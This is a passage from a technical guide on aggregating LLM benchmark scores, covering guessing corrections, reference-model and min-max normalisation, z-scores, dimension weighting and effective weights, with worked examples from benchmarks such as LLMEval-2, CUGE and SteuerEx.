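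MuSR, another test on the leaderboard, has subtasks with different numbers of options, so Hugging Face corrected each subtask's score before averaging them. The accuracies below are from Hugging Face's own example.

| Subtask | Options | Accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 2 | 70% | 40 |
| Object placement | 5 | 40% | 25 |
| Team allocation | 3 | 60% | 40 |
| Average | | 56.7% | 35 |

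Correcting the average accuracy by the average guessing score would give 33.9 instead of 35, so the order of the steps matters.

The correction can also change a ranking. Suppose that on the first two subtasks, one model gets 70% and 40% right and another gets 60% and 52%. The second model has the higher average accuracy, 56% against 55%, but the first has the higher average after the correction, 32.5 against 30. This happens because each percentage point above chance adds two points to the corrected score when there are two options, but only 1.25 when there are five. The correction is reasonable if the aim is to estimate what the models know, but it gives tests with few options more influence.

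Setting scores below chance to 0 introduces a small upward bias. A guesser who answers 100 two-option questions will sometimes get 45 right, which becomes 0 instead of −10, and sometimes 55, which becomes 10. Over many such tests, the guesser's corrected score averages about 4 instead of 0. With 100 five-option questions, it averages about 2. Keeping the negative scores until after averaging would remove the bias.

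Guessing is usually a minor concern for answers that people grade, because a model is unlikely to write a good essay by luck. Correcting for guessing matters when a total combines human grades with multiple-choice results. For example, a model that gets 62.5% on four-option questions and a mean of 3 on a 1-to-5 scale is halfway between the floor and the maximum on both. The two results come out equal only if the scoring method subtracts both floors, which are 25% for the questions and 1 for the grades.

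### Dividing by a reference model's score

All the methods so far take their end points from the test. Some evaluators instead ask how a model compares with a particular other model:

z = 100 × x / x_ref

where x_ref is the reference model's score. The reference can be the current leader or a weak baseline.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-3*, use the leader. They later renamed the benchmark LLMEval-Fair. It holds about 220,000 questions, mostly from exams at Chinese universities, and draws 1,000 at random for each test. A language model, GPT-4o, marks every answer from 0 to 3, and human experts checked a sample of its marks. The benchmark has an absolute and a relative score:

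S_model = 100 × (sum of the marks) / (1,000 × 3)

R_model = 100 × S_model / S_leader

The leader is Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, a ByteDance model from April 2025, with an absolute score of 93.67.

| Model | Absolute score | Relative score | Relative score if a new leader got 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 93.67 | 100 | 96.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.36 | 96.47 | 93.15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.60 | 78.57 | 75.88 |

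The last column is hypothetical. When a new model takes the lead, the evaluator has to multiply every old relative score by the old leader's absolute score and divide it by the new leader's. DeepSeek-V3 would lose 3.3 points even though its answers hadn't changed, and any earlier citation of its 96.47 would be outdated. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping the old reference, in which case the new leader would score 103.6. LLMEval still used Doubao as the reference in May 2026, on a leaderboard with 59 models. A relative score of 100 can also mislead people who don't read the notes, since Doubao lost 6.33 of the 100 available points.

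A relative score can correct for some of the luck in which random questions each model gets. If a model gets an easier set, the leader's score on that set will also be higher, so dividing by it removes some of the advantage. This works only if the evaluator tests the leader again on each set. In the published table, every relative score is the absolute score divided by the same 93.67, even for GPT-4 Turbo, which was tested in the second half of 2023, long before Doubao came out. Dividing by one constant adds no information to the absolute scores, so it cannot correct for easier or harder questions.

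Zhang and colleagues also tested five models repeatedly on fresh samples of questions. They report a variance of at most 1.63 for the relative scores, and 0.00 for Doubao. Doubao's variance is zero because its score is divided by itself, so the zero is no evidence that Doubao is stable. The other models' scores are also divided by Doubao's, so chance variation in Doubao's score changes theirs. Between the first and third samples of 1,000 questions, the other four models' scores all rose, by between 1.6 and 3.4 points. This would be expected if Doubao did slightly worse on the third sample, although the absolute scores would be needed to confirm it.

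The absolute score also has a floor problem, because a model can earn marks without knowing the answers. To enlarge the question bank, Zhang and colleagues split multiple-choice questions into separate true-or-false statements. In their published example, a question with four options becomes four statements, three of them false. A model that always answered "false" would get three of the four right, and each correct answer earns at least 2 of the 3 marks if the explanation is partly reasonable. LLMEval-Fair does not subtract marks to correct for such guessing.

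Dividing each dimension score by a reference model's score in that dimension can change the ranking, whereas dividing every total by the leader's total cannot. Each raw point counts for more in a dimension where the reference model scores lower. In the worked example, model A scores 70 in reasoning and 50 in writing, and model B scores 45 and 87.5. With equal weights and a reference model that scores 40 in both dimensions, B leads by 165.6% to 150%. If the reference model instead scores 30 in reasoning and 60 in writing, A leads by 158.3% to 147.9%.

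CUGE, the 2021 Chinese benchmark that combines dataset scores into capability scores, divided by a baseline in this way. It was graded automatically, with a different metric for each kind of task. Some metrics, such as the translation metric BLEU, produce much smaller numbers than others, and Yao and colleagues were concerned that a plain average would mostly reflect the metrics with large numbers. They therefore divided each score by that of mT5-Small, a small language model. The table shows their results for CPM-2, the best of the four models they tested.

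| Capability | mT5-Small | CPM-2 | CPM-2 relative to mT5-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding words and sentences | 87.70 | 91.60 | 104 |
| Understanding longer texts | 41.50 | 86.10 | 207 |
| Finding information | 29.20 | 35.90 | 123 |
| Generating text | 33.10 | 35.90 | 108 |
| Conversation | 8.76 | 13.12 | 150 |
| Translation | 9.10 | 26.20 | 288 |
| Mathematics | 18.40 | 69.40 | 377 |

CPM-2 gained 17.1 raw points in translation and 44.6 in understanding longer texts, but on the relative scale these gains become 188 and 107 points. Translation and mathematics together account for 71% of CPM-2's total gain over the baseline, mT5-Small. The relative scale also magnifies chance errors in the baseline's scores. If mT5-Small had scored 8.10 in translation instead of 9.10, CPM-2's relative score for translation would have been 323 instead of 288.

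The overall index that Yao and colleagues printed doesn't match their description. They describe it as an average of the normalised scores, which would be 194 for CPM-2, but they printed 157. Dividing the sum of CPM-2's seven raw scores by the sum of mT5-Small's gives 157. The printed figures for the other two models, 152 and 117, also fit that calculation, while averages of their normalised scores would be 183 and 124. In a ratio of sums, the metrics with large numbers dominate again, which is the problem that normalisation was meant to solve. The order of the four models is the same either way, so comparing ranks would not reveal the discrepancy.

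### Stretching between the worst and the best model

Min-max normalisation takes both end points from the models in the test:

z = 100 × (x − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

The best model in each dimension always gets 100 and the worst always gets 0. The method is popular where raw scores have no natural limits. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) used it to compare ten models on four data-science competitions, in which an agent had to build a prediction program within 4, 10 or 20 minutes. Scoring was automatic. Some competitions measured prediction errors, where lower is better, so Pinchuk reversed the sign of those results before applying the formula to each competition and time limit separately.

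Min-max gives every dimension the same range whether the models differ a lot or hardly at all. In one of these competitions, with the 20-minute limit, most models had errors close to 0.0562, and many were within a few ten-thousandths of the best, but the best model still got the top score and the worst got 0. In another competition, the best error was 0.065 and one model's was 0.108, a difference that would matter to anyone using the predictions.

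A single very bad result, by contrast, raises the other models' scores. In a third competition, one model had a median error of about 10.2 with the 10-minute limit, while a good result was around 8.7. With those two values as end points, a model with an error of 8.75 would get 97 out of 100. Pinchuk's main ranking uses each model's best normalised score across the three time limits, so a model may benefit from a time limit at which a competitor did very badly.

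The most serious objection to min-max is that adding a third model can reverse the order of two others. With weights of 0.6 on reasoning and 0.4 on writing, A and B tie at 62 under fixed end points, regardless of which other models are tested. The table shows the effect of adding one of two weak models, C or D. It also includes z-scores, which are discussed below.

| Models in the test | Min-max: A | Min-max: B | Z-scores: A | Z-scores: B |
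|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 60 | 40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| A, B and C (reasoning 10, writing 40) | 68.4 | 75.0 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| A, B and D (reasoning 40, writing 10) | 80.6 | 50.0 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Adding C moves B from second place to first, even though C is worse than both A and B in both dimensions. Without C, the reasoning scores span 25 points, so each raw point is worth 100 / 25 = 4 rescaled points, or 2.4 in the total. C widens that span to 60, which reduces the value of a raw reasoning point to 1.0 in the total. The value of a raw writing point falls much less, from 1.07 to 0.84, so A's lead in reasoning loses more value than B's lead in writing. D, which is also worse than A and B in both dimensions, widens the span of writing scores instead and puts A further ahead. An evaluator could therefore favor A or B by choosing which weak model to include.

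People who study decisions with several criteria have known about such reversals for decades. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) credits Belton and Gear (1983) with first demonstrating one, in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for weighing options. The paper argues that reversals become possible when the benchmarks measure too few independent abilities for the number of models, which would make them possible on most large leaderboards. This argument can apply only to totals that depend on the set of models. In a weighted sum with fixed end points, C's scores don't affect the totals of A and B.

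Replacing scores with ranks still leaves the results dependent on which other models are included. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) gives an example with history questions in which adding an old model, Llama-2, changes the average ranks near the top of the list. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out the same problem with the mean win rate, which averages how often a model beats the others. Comparing two models only by counting the tasks on which one beats the other avoids the problem for that pair.

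Min-max scaling would also have reversed the order of two models in LLMEval-1, Xunfei-xinghuo and Baichuan-7B-Align, which came third and fourth on the plain average of the five human-graded criteria.

| Criterion | Range of the 12 models, in stars | Xunfei: stars | Baichuan: stars | Xunfei: min-max | Baichuan: min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.933–2.709 | 2.391 | 2.401 | 59.0 | 60.3 |
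| Informativeness | 1.964–2.817 | 2.523 | 2.453 | 65.5 | 57.3 |
| Fluency | 2.408–2.870 | 2.745 | 2.720 | 72.9 | 67.5 |
| Coherence | 2.247–2.832 | 2.633 | 2.627 | 66.0 | 65.0 |
| Harmlessness | 2.826–2.964 | 2.904 | 2.964 | 56.5 | 100 |
| Average | | 2.639 | 2.633 | 64.0 | 70.0 |

With the fixed 1-to-3 scale, the two are practically tied at 82.0 and 81.7. Min-max puts Baichuan 6 points ahead, entirely because of harmlessness. All 12 models did well on that criterion, and their scores span only 0.138 stars, or 6.9 points out of 100 on the fixed scale. Min-max stretches that range to 100 points, so Baichuan's lead of 0.06 stars becomes 43.5 points. If a purchaser cares more about harmlessness than about fluency, it is better to give harmlessness a larger weight openly.

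Min-max scaling can also give a false picture of a single model's strengths. *SciCore-Mol* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses it to scale five chemistry abilities for radar charts, and concludes that its own model has the most balanced profile. When the end points come from the tested models, a profile shows how a model compares with its competitors. A model that scores 40 in one ability and 80 in another isn't necessarily worse at the first, because its competitors may be better there. Adding a competitor could also make a balanced profile look uneven.

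### Standardising by mean and spread

Z-scores replace the two extreme models with the average and the spread of all models:

z = (x − mean of all models) / (standard deviation of all models)

The previous section used the same formula to adjust each grader's marks. Here, the mean and standard deviation come from the models' scores within one dimension. Each dimension's scores then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which also changes how much that dimension influences the total.

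One unusual model affects z-scores less than min-max scores, especially when there are many models, because every model contributes to the mean and the standard deviation. With few models, one can still have a large effect. In the example with A and B, adding C reverses the order under z-scores too, and adding D puts A further ahead. The LLMEval-1 models also change places, because the standard deviation is only 0.046 stars for harmlessness and 0.248 for accuracy, so a difference of a tenth of a star in harmlessness counts more than five times as much as the same difference in accuracy.

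Z-scores are also harder to interpret than a percentage of the usable range. A model can have a z-score of 2 in a dimension where all models fail. Its z-score will also fall as better models join the test, even if its answers stay the same. Z-scores therefore suit a one-off comparison of a large, fixed group of models better than a leaderboard that runs for years.

### Fixing the end points in advance

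The best way to rescale human grades is almost always to subtract the lowest possible mark and divide by the range of possible marks. The ends of the scale stay fixed when models are added or removed, and anyone can recalculate the score. Min-max scaling and z-scores are useful when a scale has no fixed ends, but star scales and most rubrics have them.

Some automatic metrics, such as prediction error, can be arbitrarily large, so they have no worst possible value to use as the lower end point L. An evaluator can still choose end points once, publish them and use them for every later model. For example, L could be the score of a simple baseline program, and the upper end point U could be the best result from the first round. Later models may score below 0 or above 100, and it is better to leave those scores as they are than to move the end points. If the end points do have to change, the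 evaluator can recalculate all old scores from the raw ones, if those were published.

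## From question scores to dimension scores when dimensions differ in size

Once every score is on a scale from 0 to 100, the evaluator has to decide how much each question counts in the average. Dimensions rarely have the same number of questions, and long questions are often worth more points than short ones. Some ways of averaging give more weight to dimensions with more questions or more points, so one dimension can dominate the total even if no one intended it to.

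### Three averages and the weights they imply

Suppose a test has N questions in D dimensions, and n_d of the questions belong to dimension d. Question q is worth at most p_q points, the questions in dimension d are worth P_d points together, and the whole test is worth P points. If z_q is a model's score on question q, from 0 to 100, the three usual totals are:

- Pooled average over questions: T = (sum of z_q over all questions) / N
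- Pooled average over points: T = (sum of p_q × z_q over all questions) / P
- Average of dimension averages: T = (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_D) / D

All three are weighted sums of dimension scores, with these weights:

| | Weight of one question in dimension d | Weight of dimension d |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over questions | 1 / N | n_d / N |
| Pooled over points | p_q / P | P_d / P |
| Average of dimension averages | 1 / (D × n_d) | 1 / D |

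When the evaluator pools points, the dimension score is the share of available points the model earned. This can differ from the plain mean of the question scores if some questions are worth more than others.

A test might have 80 reasoning questions worth 5 points each and 20 writing questions worth 30 points each. Writing then has 20% of the questions and 60% of the points, but half the weight if the evaluator averages the two dimension scores. A model that scores 70% in reasoning and 50% in writing gets a total of 66% if every question counts equally, 58% if every point counts equally and 60% if both dimensions count equally. The three totals are the same if the dimensions have the same number of questions and the same number of points, or if the model gets the same score in each dimension.

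### LLMEval-2 recalculated

LLMEval-2, which Zhang and colleagues ran in the summer of 2023, has 480 questions in 12 academic subjects. An objective question, such as multiple choice, is worth 5 points, with 3 for the answer and 2 for the explanation. A subjective question, such as an essay, is worth 14 points, with 5 for accuracy and 3 each for informativeness, fluency and logic. One essay question therefore counts as much as 2.8 multiple-choice questions, largely because graders mark it on four criteria instead of two.

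The number of questions of each type matters here, but the paper gives only rough and conflicting figures. One passage describes equal numbers, and another describes about 25 to 30 objective and 10 to 15 subjective questions per subject. The published averages allow a more exact estimate. GPT-4 also graded all the answers, apparently in whole points, so each average of its grades should be a whole number divided by the number of questions. These averages fit 176 subjective questions (4.545 is 800 / 176, for example) and 304 objective questions (2.395 is 728 / 304), which add up to 480. This split, and everything calculated from it below, is inferred from the tables.

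The test has 304 objective questions worth 5 points each, for 1,520 points, and 176 subjective questions worth 14 points each, for 2,464 points. Subjective questions are 37% of the questions but 62% of the points.

Ecosyste.ms' *LLMEVAL-2 Chinese large Language Model evaluation II* (2023), a copy of the benchmark's documentation, gives the formula for the published total. The formula divides the points a model earned in each subject by the points available, then averages the 12 percentages. Since every subject has 40 questions and a similar mix of question types, pooling the points from all subjects should give a similar total. For all 20 models, the pooled average is within half a point of the published total. If the recalculation assumed equal numbers of the two question types, it would miss the total of one model, MiniMax-abab5, by 2.4 points.

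The table gives the human grades of the top seven models and three ways of combining them.

| Model | Objective, % | Subjective, % | Published total | Points pooled | Questions count equally | Types count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.96 | 90.18 | 86.72 | 86.66 | 84.34 | 85.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.04 | 84.76 | 80.71 | 80.67 | 77.97 | 79.40 |
| Xunfei-Xinghuo | 73.42 | 80.86 | 78.05 | 78.02 | 76.15 | 77.14 |
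| Baichuan-13B-Chat | 68.62 | 83.41 | 77.51 | 77.77 | 74.04 | 76.01 |
| MiniMax-abab5 | 67.30 | 84.37 | 77.47 | 77.86 | 73.56 | 75.84 |
| NewBing | 75.60 | 78.74 | 77.28 | 77.54 | 76.75 | 77.17 |
| Claude | 67.72 | 80.74 | 75.57 | 75.77 | 72.50 | 74.23 |

NewBing, Microsoft's chatbot, came sixth. It ranked second on objective questions but only eighth on subjective ones, so any method that gave subjective questions less weight would have helped it. If all 480 questions count equally, NewBing rises to third. It is also third if the two types count equally, but its lead over Xunfei-Xinghuo is then only 0.03 points, effectively a tie.

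NewBing falls behind Xunfei-Xinghuo once subjective questions have more than 2.18 / (2.18 + 2.13) = 50.6% of the weight, because Xunfei-Xinghuo is 2.13 points better on subjective questions and NewBing is 2.18 points better on objective ones. The same calculation gives thresholds of 59.6% for MiniMax and 59.9% for Baichuan. The actual weight is 62%, about two percentage points above the highest threshold. If essays had been worth 12 points instead of 14, and every model had earned the same percentages, NewBing would have come fourth.

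An essay arguably deserves more weight than a multiple-choice question because it gives graders more to judge. But it isn't obvious that the right ratio is 2.8, and the order of the models ranked third to sixth depends on it. That order is better attributed to the point scheme than to differences between the models.

### How ungraded answers can reverse a result

So far, every model has had the same number of graded answers in each dimension. If some answers are missing, pooling weights the dimensions differently for each model, and a model that scores higher than another in every dimension can still get a lower total. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

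Suppose a test has 90 easy and 90 hard questions, and graders get through only 100 answers per model.

| | Easy: answers graded | Easy: mean score | Hard: answers graded | Hard: mean score | Pooled average | Average of the two means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 45 | 65 |
| Model B | 90 | 80 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 55 |

A is 10 points better on easy questions and 10 points better on hard ones, but B leads by 30 points in the pooled average because most of its graded answers are to easy questions. If e_A and e_B are the shares of easy questions among each model's graded answers, the gap is

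T_A − T_B = 10 + 50 × (e_A − e_B)

The 50 is the difference in score between easy and hard questions. B scores higher than A when its share of easy questions is more than 20 percentage points above A's.

An imbalance that large would be hard to overlook, but a much smaller one can reverse the ranking when two models have similar scores. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and A averages 81 on the easy ones and 31 on the hard ones, while B averages 80 and 30. With all answers graded, A wins by 56 to 55. If four of A's easy answers are missing and its average in each group stays the same, its pooled average falls to 54.96 and B wins.

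Averaging within each group first removes the problem in this example. It works as long as the questions with missing answers are no easier or harder than the rest of their group. Counting missing answers as zero doesn't help, because B would still lead A by 41.7 to 25. A zero is appropriate when the model failed to answer, but not when a grader didn't grade the answer. When few answers are missing, the safest comparison uses only the questions on which both models have grades.

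Missing grades are common in large human evaluations, and they are unlikely to be random. In *TencentLLMEval*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2023) let graders skip professional questions they could not judge when comparing two models' answers. Domain experts reviewed these questions later. Without that review, the hardest questions would have been the most likely to be missing. Xie and colleagues also discard all the work of graders who fail two reliability checks. They send the affected samples to an expert panel if these exceed 15% of the whole evaluation, 30% of a major area or 15% of an important task, so smaller losses can presumably remain. Because a lost comparison removes both models' answers, each area shrinks equally for both models, even if some areas shrink more than others. A model that is ahead in every area therefore stays ahead in the total.

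### Equal quotas, equal weights and examiners' points

The simplest way to prevent differences in size is to write the same number of questions for each dimension. The pooled average over questions then equals the average of dimension averages, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between them. LLMEval-2 does this for its 12 subjects, with 40 questions each. But a quota equalizes only the grouping it applies to, and the mix of objective and subjective questions still varies by subject. A subject with 25 objective and 15 subjective questions has 63% of its points on subjective questions, while one with 30 and 10 has 48%. This variation probably explains why the recalculated totals differ slightly from the published ones.

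When it is impractical to give every dimension the same number of questions, an evaluator can still weight the dimensions equally. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their work, graded automatically with methods that include language-model judges and checks of numerical constraints. The tasks fall into six occupational domains of different sizes, such as human resources with 11 tasks and procurement and operations with 23. Lu and colleagues average the task scores within each domain and then average the six domain scores. A human resources task therefore counts for 1.5% of the total score (1/6 × 1/11), and a procurement task for 0.7%. Their reason for weighting the domains equally is that an agent needs to be competent in all of the occupations before it is ready for production use.

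In AlphaEval the choice hardly matters. The best of the 14 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, has a published total of 64.4. If all 94 tasks counted equally, its total would be 66.8, and all 14 combinations would rank in the same order. The largest domain is only about twice the size of the smallest, and combinations that do well in one domain tend to do well in others. However, the lead of Kimi K2.5 in Codex over MiniMax M2.5 in Claude Code would shrink from 2.2 points to less than 0.1.

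A domain's size can also be measured by the hours of work its tasks require. Lu and colleagues estimated that human professionals would need 2,420 hours for all the tasks, including 946 for the 11 software engineering tasks. Software engineering makes up 12% of the tasks and 39% of the hours, but 17% of the published total, which weights domains equally. A firm that wants to know how much labour an agent could replace would do better to weight domains by hours, even though equal weights look more neutral.

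Equal weights are harder to defend when some dimensions are tiny. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteuerEx, a benchmark built from German university examinations in tax law. It has 115 questions in six categories, and the examiners had already assigned points to each question, 1,035.5 in total. Wind and colleagues break each reference solution into legal statements worth 0.5 to 13 points, and a language model decides how many points an answer earns. The total score is the pooled average over points.

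| | Corporate tax and fundamentals | Fiscal code, income tax, partnerships and value-added tax |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 15 |
| Graded statements | 509 | 243 |
| Points | 530.5 | 505 |
| Weight if questions count equally | 87% | 13% |
| Weight by points | 51% | 49% |
| Weight if categories count equally | 33% | 67% |

If the six categories counted equally, 15 questions would make up two thirds of the total. Each of the three questions on the fiscal code would count for 5.6% of the total, almost 19 times as much as a question on the fundamentals of tax law. Scores for small dimensions also have larger chance errors, and weighting the categories equally would pass these on to the total. Counting questions equally instead would give a long case worth 43 points the same weight as a short question worth 5.

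The examiners' points are a reasonable compromise because they partly reflect how much each question tests. Questions in the four small categories average 16 graded statements, compared with 5 in the two large ones. But they average more than six times as many points, because the average statement is also worth about twice as much. The statements within a question also aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands the facts of a case at the start can lose points on many later statements.

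Points also make it harder to see where a difference between totals comes from. Wind and colleagues compared their model, SteuerLLM, with Open-SteuerLLM, a version they trained without some private data. The open version does as well in corporate tax (38% for both) and slightly better in fundamentals (42% against 41%), and these two categories hold 100 of the 115 questions. Yet its total is 23%, compared with 28% for SteuerLLM. They attribute the loss mainly to the small categories, such as the fiscal code, where the score falls from 14% to 6%. It is hard to say how much each category contributed, because the published category scores do not add up exactly to the totals. The difference between the totals is also not statistically significant. A reader who saw only the totals might still conclude that the private data had made the model better at tax law in general.

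### When size should count

These designs all correct for differences in the number of questions per dimension. The opposite view is that dimensions should differ in size because people use models more for some things than for others. If 60% of users' requests are for writing and 60% of the test questions are about writing, the pooled average over questions estimates how well the model would do on a typical request. An average of dimension averages would instead estimate how well it would do for a user whose requests were spread equally across the dimensions.

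Xie and colleagues argue for this approach. They want the number of questions in a category to be proportional to its importance and complexity, with importance based partly on how popular a task is in real online systems. In one of their experiments, three people marked each answer as a fail, a pass or excellent. More than 65% of the grades were in two of the six areas, basic language tasks and text generation. However, the published total is the plain average of the six areas, which gives these two only a third of the weight. GPT-4's share of excellent answers is 0.35 by this method and would be 0.40 if every grade counted equally. The three models tested rank in the same order both ways, but averaging by area discards the differences in popularity that the question counts were meant to reflect.

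The averaging method has a larger effect in another of their experiments, in which GPT-4 marked the answers of 11 models from 1 to 10. Baichuan2-13B-Chat comes fourth in the average of the six areas but would be seventh in a pooled average. It owes the higher place to multi-turn dialogue, where it scored 8.05 and no other model got more than 6.05. Dialogue makes up 3.4% of the questions (173 of 5,092) but a sixth of the published average. Xie and colleagues considered GPT-4 unusable as a grader of dialogue, because it agreed with people much less often than people agreed with each other. Equal weights therefore made the model's rank depend on some of the least reliable grades in the test.

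The argument for letting larger dimensions count more depends on how well the questions represent real use, and few benchmarks are a sample of real use. *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) took many of its questions from an online chat service, but it added difficult problems written by researchers and then removed the half of the questions that three existing models had answered best. The final benchmark has 124 questions on professional knowledge and 38 open-ended ones, such as requests for advice. There may be few open-ended questions because users seldom ask them, or because the three models already answered them well. LLMEval-2's documentation also mentions the distribution of online questions, but the benchmark's equal quotas of 40 questions per subject cannot reflect that distribution.

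Popularity also differs from importance. In the human-graded experiment by Xie and colleagues, safety accounts for about 4% of the grades, so a model could do badly on every safety question and lose very little in a pooled average. Few users or developers would want that.

It therefore seems best to choose the number of questions in each dimension separately from its weight. The evaluator writes enough questions to measure each dimension well, then sets the weights from usage data or a judgment about importance. Weighting each dimension by its share of real use gives the same result, on average, as a test whose dimension sizes match real use, and rare dimensions can still have plenty of questions. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them without writing new questions.

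### Questions that belong to several dimensions

A question about a legal contract in French might test both law and translation. If it counts fully in both dimension scores, an average of those scores gives it extra weight:

weight of question q = (1 / D) × (sum of 1 / n_d over the dimensions that q belongs to)

If LALA's total were the average of its three overlapping category scores, a question in both smaller categories (96 and 77 questions) would count about four times as much as one in only the largest (177 questions).

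Alternatively, each shared question can be divided among its dimensions, so that a question belonging to k dimensions counts as 1/k of a question in each. The sizes of the dimensions then add up to N, and weighting the dimension scores by these sizes gives exactly the pooled average over questions. But a question that belongs to law and one other dimension then counts only half in the law score, even if it tests law perfectly well. For this reason, it is better to count shared questions fully in the dimension scores and calculate the total separately.

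Wind and colleagues avoid overlap by assigning every question to exactly one category. Lu and colleagues likewise assign every task to exactly one domain. Each of their tasks uses at least two grading methods, and 2.8 on average, so scores by grading method would overlap heavily, and averaging them would give extra weight to the tasks with the most methods.

### Criteria that do not apply to every question

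Criteria can be missing from a question by design. Liu and colleagues use different criteria for different types of question because they consider it unfair to judge all tasks alike. Creativity matters in a story, for example, but not in a logic puzzle. They use GPT-4 as the grader, but anyone using human graders must also decide what to do about the creativity score of a logic puzzle.

Suppose an answer gets 60 for accuracy and 60 for completeness, and creativity doesn't apply. Averaging over the applicable criteria gives 60. Entering a zero for creativity gives 40, which lowers the model's score because of the type of question. Entering full marks gives 73 and reduces the differences between models, because a third of the score is the same for all of them. Only the first method makes sense, but it means each criterion is averaged over a different set of questions. If a model averages 70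 for creativity and 60 for logic, the gap may only mean that the stories were easier than the puzzles.

Whether a criterion applies should depend on the question, not the answer. Suppose graders judge the quality of sources only in answers that cite some. A model that gets 80 for accuracy and 40 for its sources has a question score of 60, and it could raise this to 80 by citing nothing. Models would also have different numbers of grades on the criterion, which can reverse a comparison between them just as ungraded answers can.

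Another difficulty with adding up points, as LLMEval-2 does, is that questions with more criteria tend to have higher maximum scores. The weight of a criterion then depends on the type of question. The right answer is worth 60% of the points on an objective question, but accuracy is worth only 36% on a subjective one. Fluency, which graders marked only on subjective questions, accounts for 528 of the 3,984 points (13%), almost as much as the explanations on all 304 objective questions (15%). Converting each question to a score from 0 to 100 before averaging keeps its weight from depending on the number of criteria. An evaluator who wants essays to count more can then give them a larger weight directly.

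## Stated weights and effective weights

An evaluator who sets the weights directly, instead of letting the number of questions set them, has to decide how to choose them. It is also easy to overlook that a dimension with a weight of 20% doesn't necessarily account for 20% of the differences between models' total scores. The five criteria of LLMEval-1 have equal weights, but one accounts for about 30% of these differences and another for about 5%.

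### Ways of choosing weights

The simplest choice is to weight all dimensions equally. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this with the four categories of its Intelligence Index, although the weights within a category differ. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version of the index, 5.0.1. Automatic tests and language-model judges do the grading.

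| Category | Weight | Tests in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 25% | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | 25% | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | 25% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | 25% | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Equal weights need no data, and an evaluator can't easily adjust them to favour a particular model. But they depend on how the evaluator divides the tests into dimensions. If Artificial Analysis split science into two categories and weighted all five equally, science would count for 40% of the index instead of 25%, even with the same tests.

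Experts can set the weights instead. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe budget allocation, in which each expert divides, say, 100 tokens among the dimensions. Experts know things that usage statistics don't record, such as how much damage a wrong dose can do. They also disagree, and averaging their tokens hides the disagreement.

A third possibility is to weight abilities by how often people need them. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* does this for six professional fields, using a taxonomy of work activities modelled on O*NET, the US database of occupations. AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether a model can complete workflows across several business apps, counts for 35% of the strategy and operations index but only 5% of the legal one. This makes sense for a reader who works in one of those fields, but weighting by frequency can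 understate failures that are rare but serious. The legal index gives 15% to not inventing things like case citations. It is hard to see how that could have a frequency, so the weight probably also reflects a judgment about how serious such errors are.

Weights can also be based on economic value. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) weights four sectors by their share of US gross domestic product (GDP): finance 8.0%, coding 5.6%, legal services 1.2% and tax 0.5%. Dividing by the sum, 15.3, gives weights of 52%, 37%, 8% and 3%. The figures come from public statistics, so nobody can accuse the company of choosing them to suit a result. They are still rough, because the coding figure is the share of the whole information sector, although programmers work in every industry, and a sector's size doesn't show how much of its work a model could do. Vals AI calls the method "a vast oversimplification".

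Finally, the evaluator can calculate weights from the scores. Principal component analysis finds the combination of dimensions along which the models differ most, so it favours dimensions that vary a lot and rise and fall together. Entropy weighting favours dimensions that separate the models well, as *A Scene Detection Complexity Metric for Infrared Small Target Detection* explains in comparing the two methods. These weights describe the tested models rather than what anyone values, even though they look objective, and adding ten new models would change them. Paruolo and colleagues note that such weights are hard to interpret and communicate, and that a simpler method replaced principal component analysis in an index of product market regulation.

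For a general ranking, equal weights on a few clearly distinct dimensions seem better than weights derived from principal components. For a particular use, weighting each ability by how often it is needed is a good starting point, as long as somebody then raises the weights of abilities whose failure has serious consequences.

### The formula for effective weights

In *Step 5*, a set of training slides on composite indicators, Kovacic explains that a weight can mean either the importance of a dimension or the trade-off between one dimension and another. In a weighted sum, the stated weight is a trade-off. With weights of 0.6 on reasoning and 0.4 on writing, 2 extra points in reasoning make up for 3 lost points in writing. How much reasoning affects the ranking also depends on how much the models differ in reasoning.

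The effective weight measures this second thing. Paruolo and colleagues trace it to work by Stanley and Wang in 1968 on combining scores in psychological tests. For dimension d it is

e_d = w_d × Cov(S_d, T) / Var(T)

The variance, Var(T), is the average squared difference between a model's total and the mean total. The covariance, Cov(S_d, T), is the average product of a model's difference from the mean score in dimension d and its difference from the mean total. It is large when the models' scores in the dimension differ a lot and the models that score high there also have high totals.

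The effective weights always add up to 1. The variance of T is the covariance of T with itself, and T is a weighted sum, so

Var(T) = Cov(w_1 S_1 + … + w_D S_D, T) = w_1 Cov(S_1, T) + … + w_D Cov(S_D, T)

Dividing both sides by Var(T) gives 1 = e_1 + … + e_D. The formula can also be written as

e_d = w_d × r_d × σ_d / σ_T

where r_d is the correlation between the dimension score and the total, and σ_d and σ_T are their standard deviations across models. Doubling the spread of a dimension therefore has much the same effect as doubling its stated weight.

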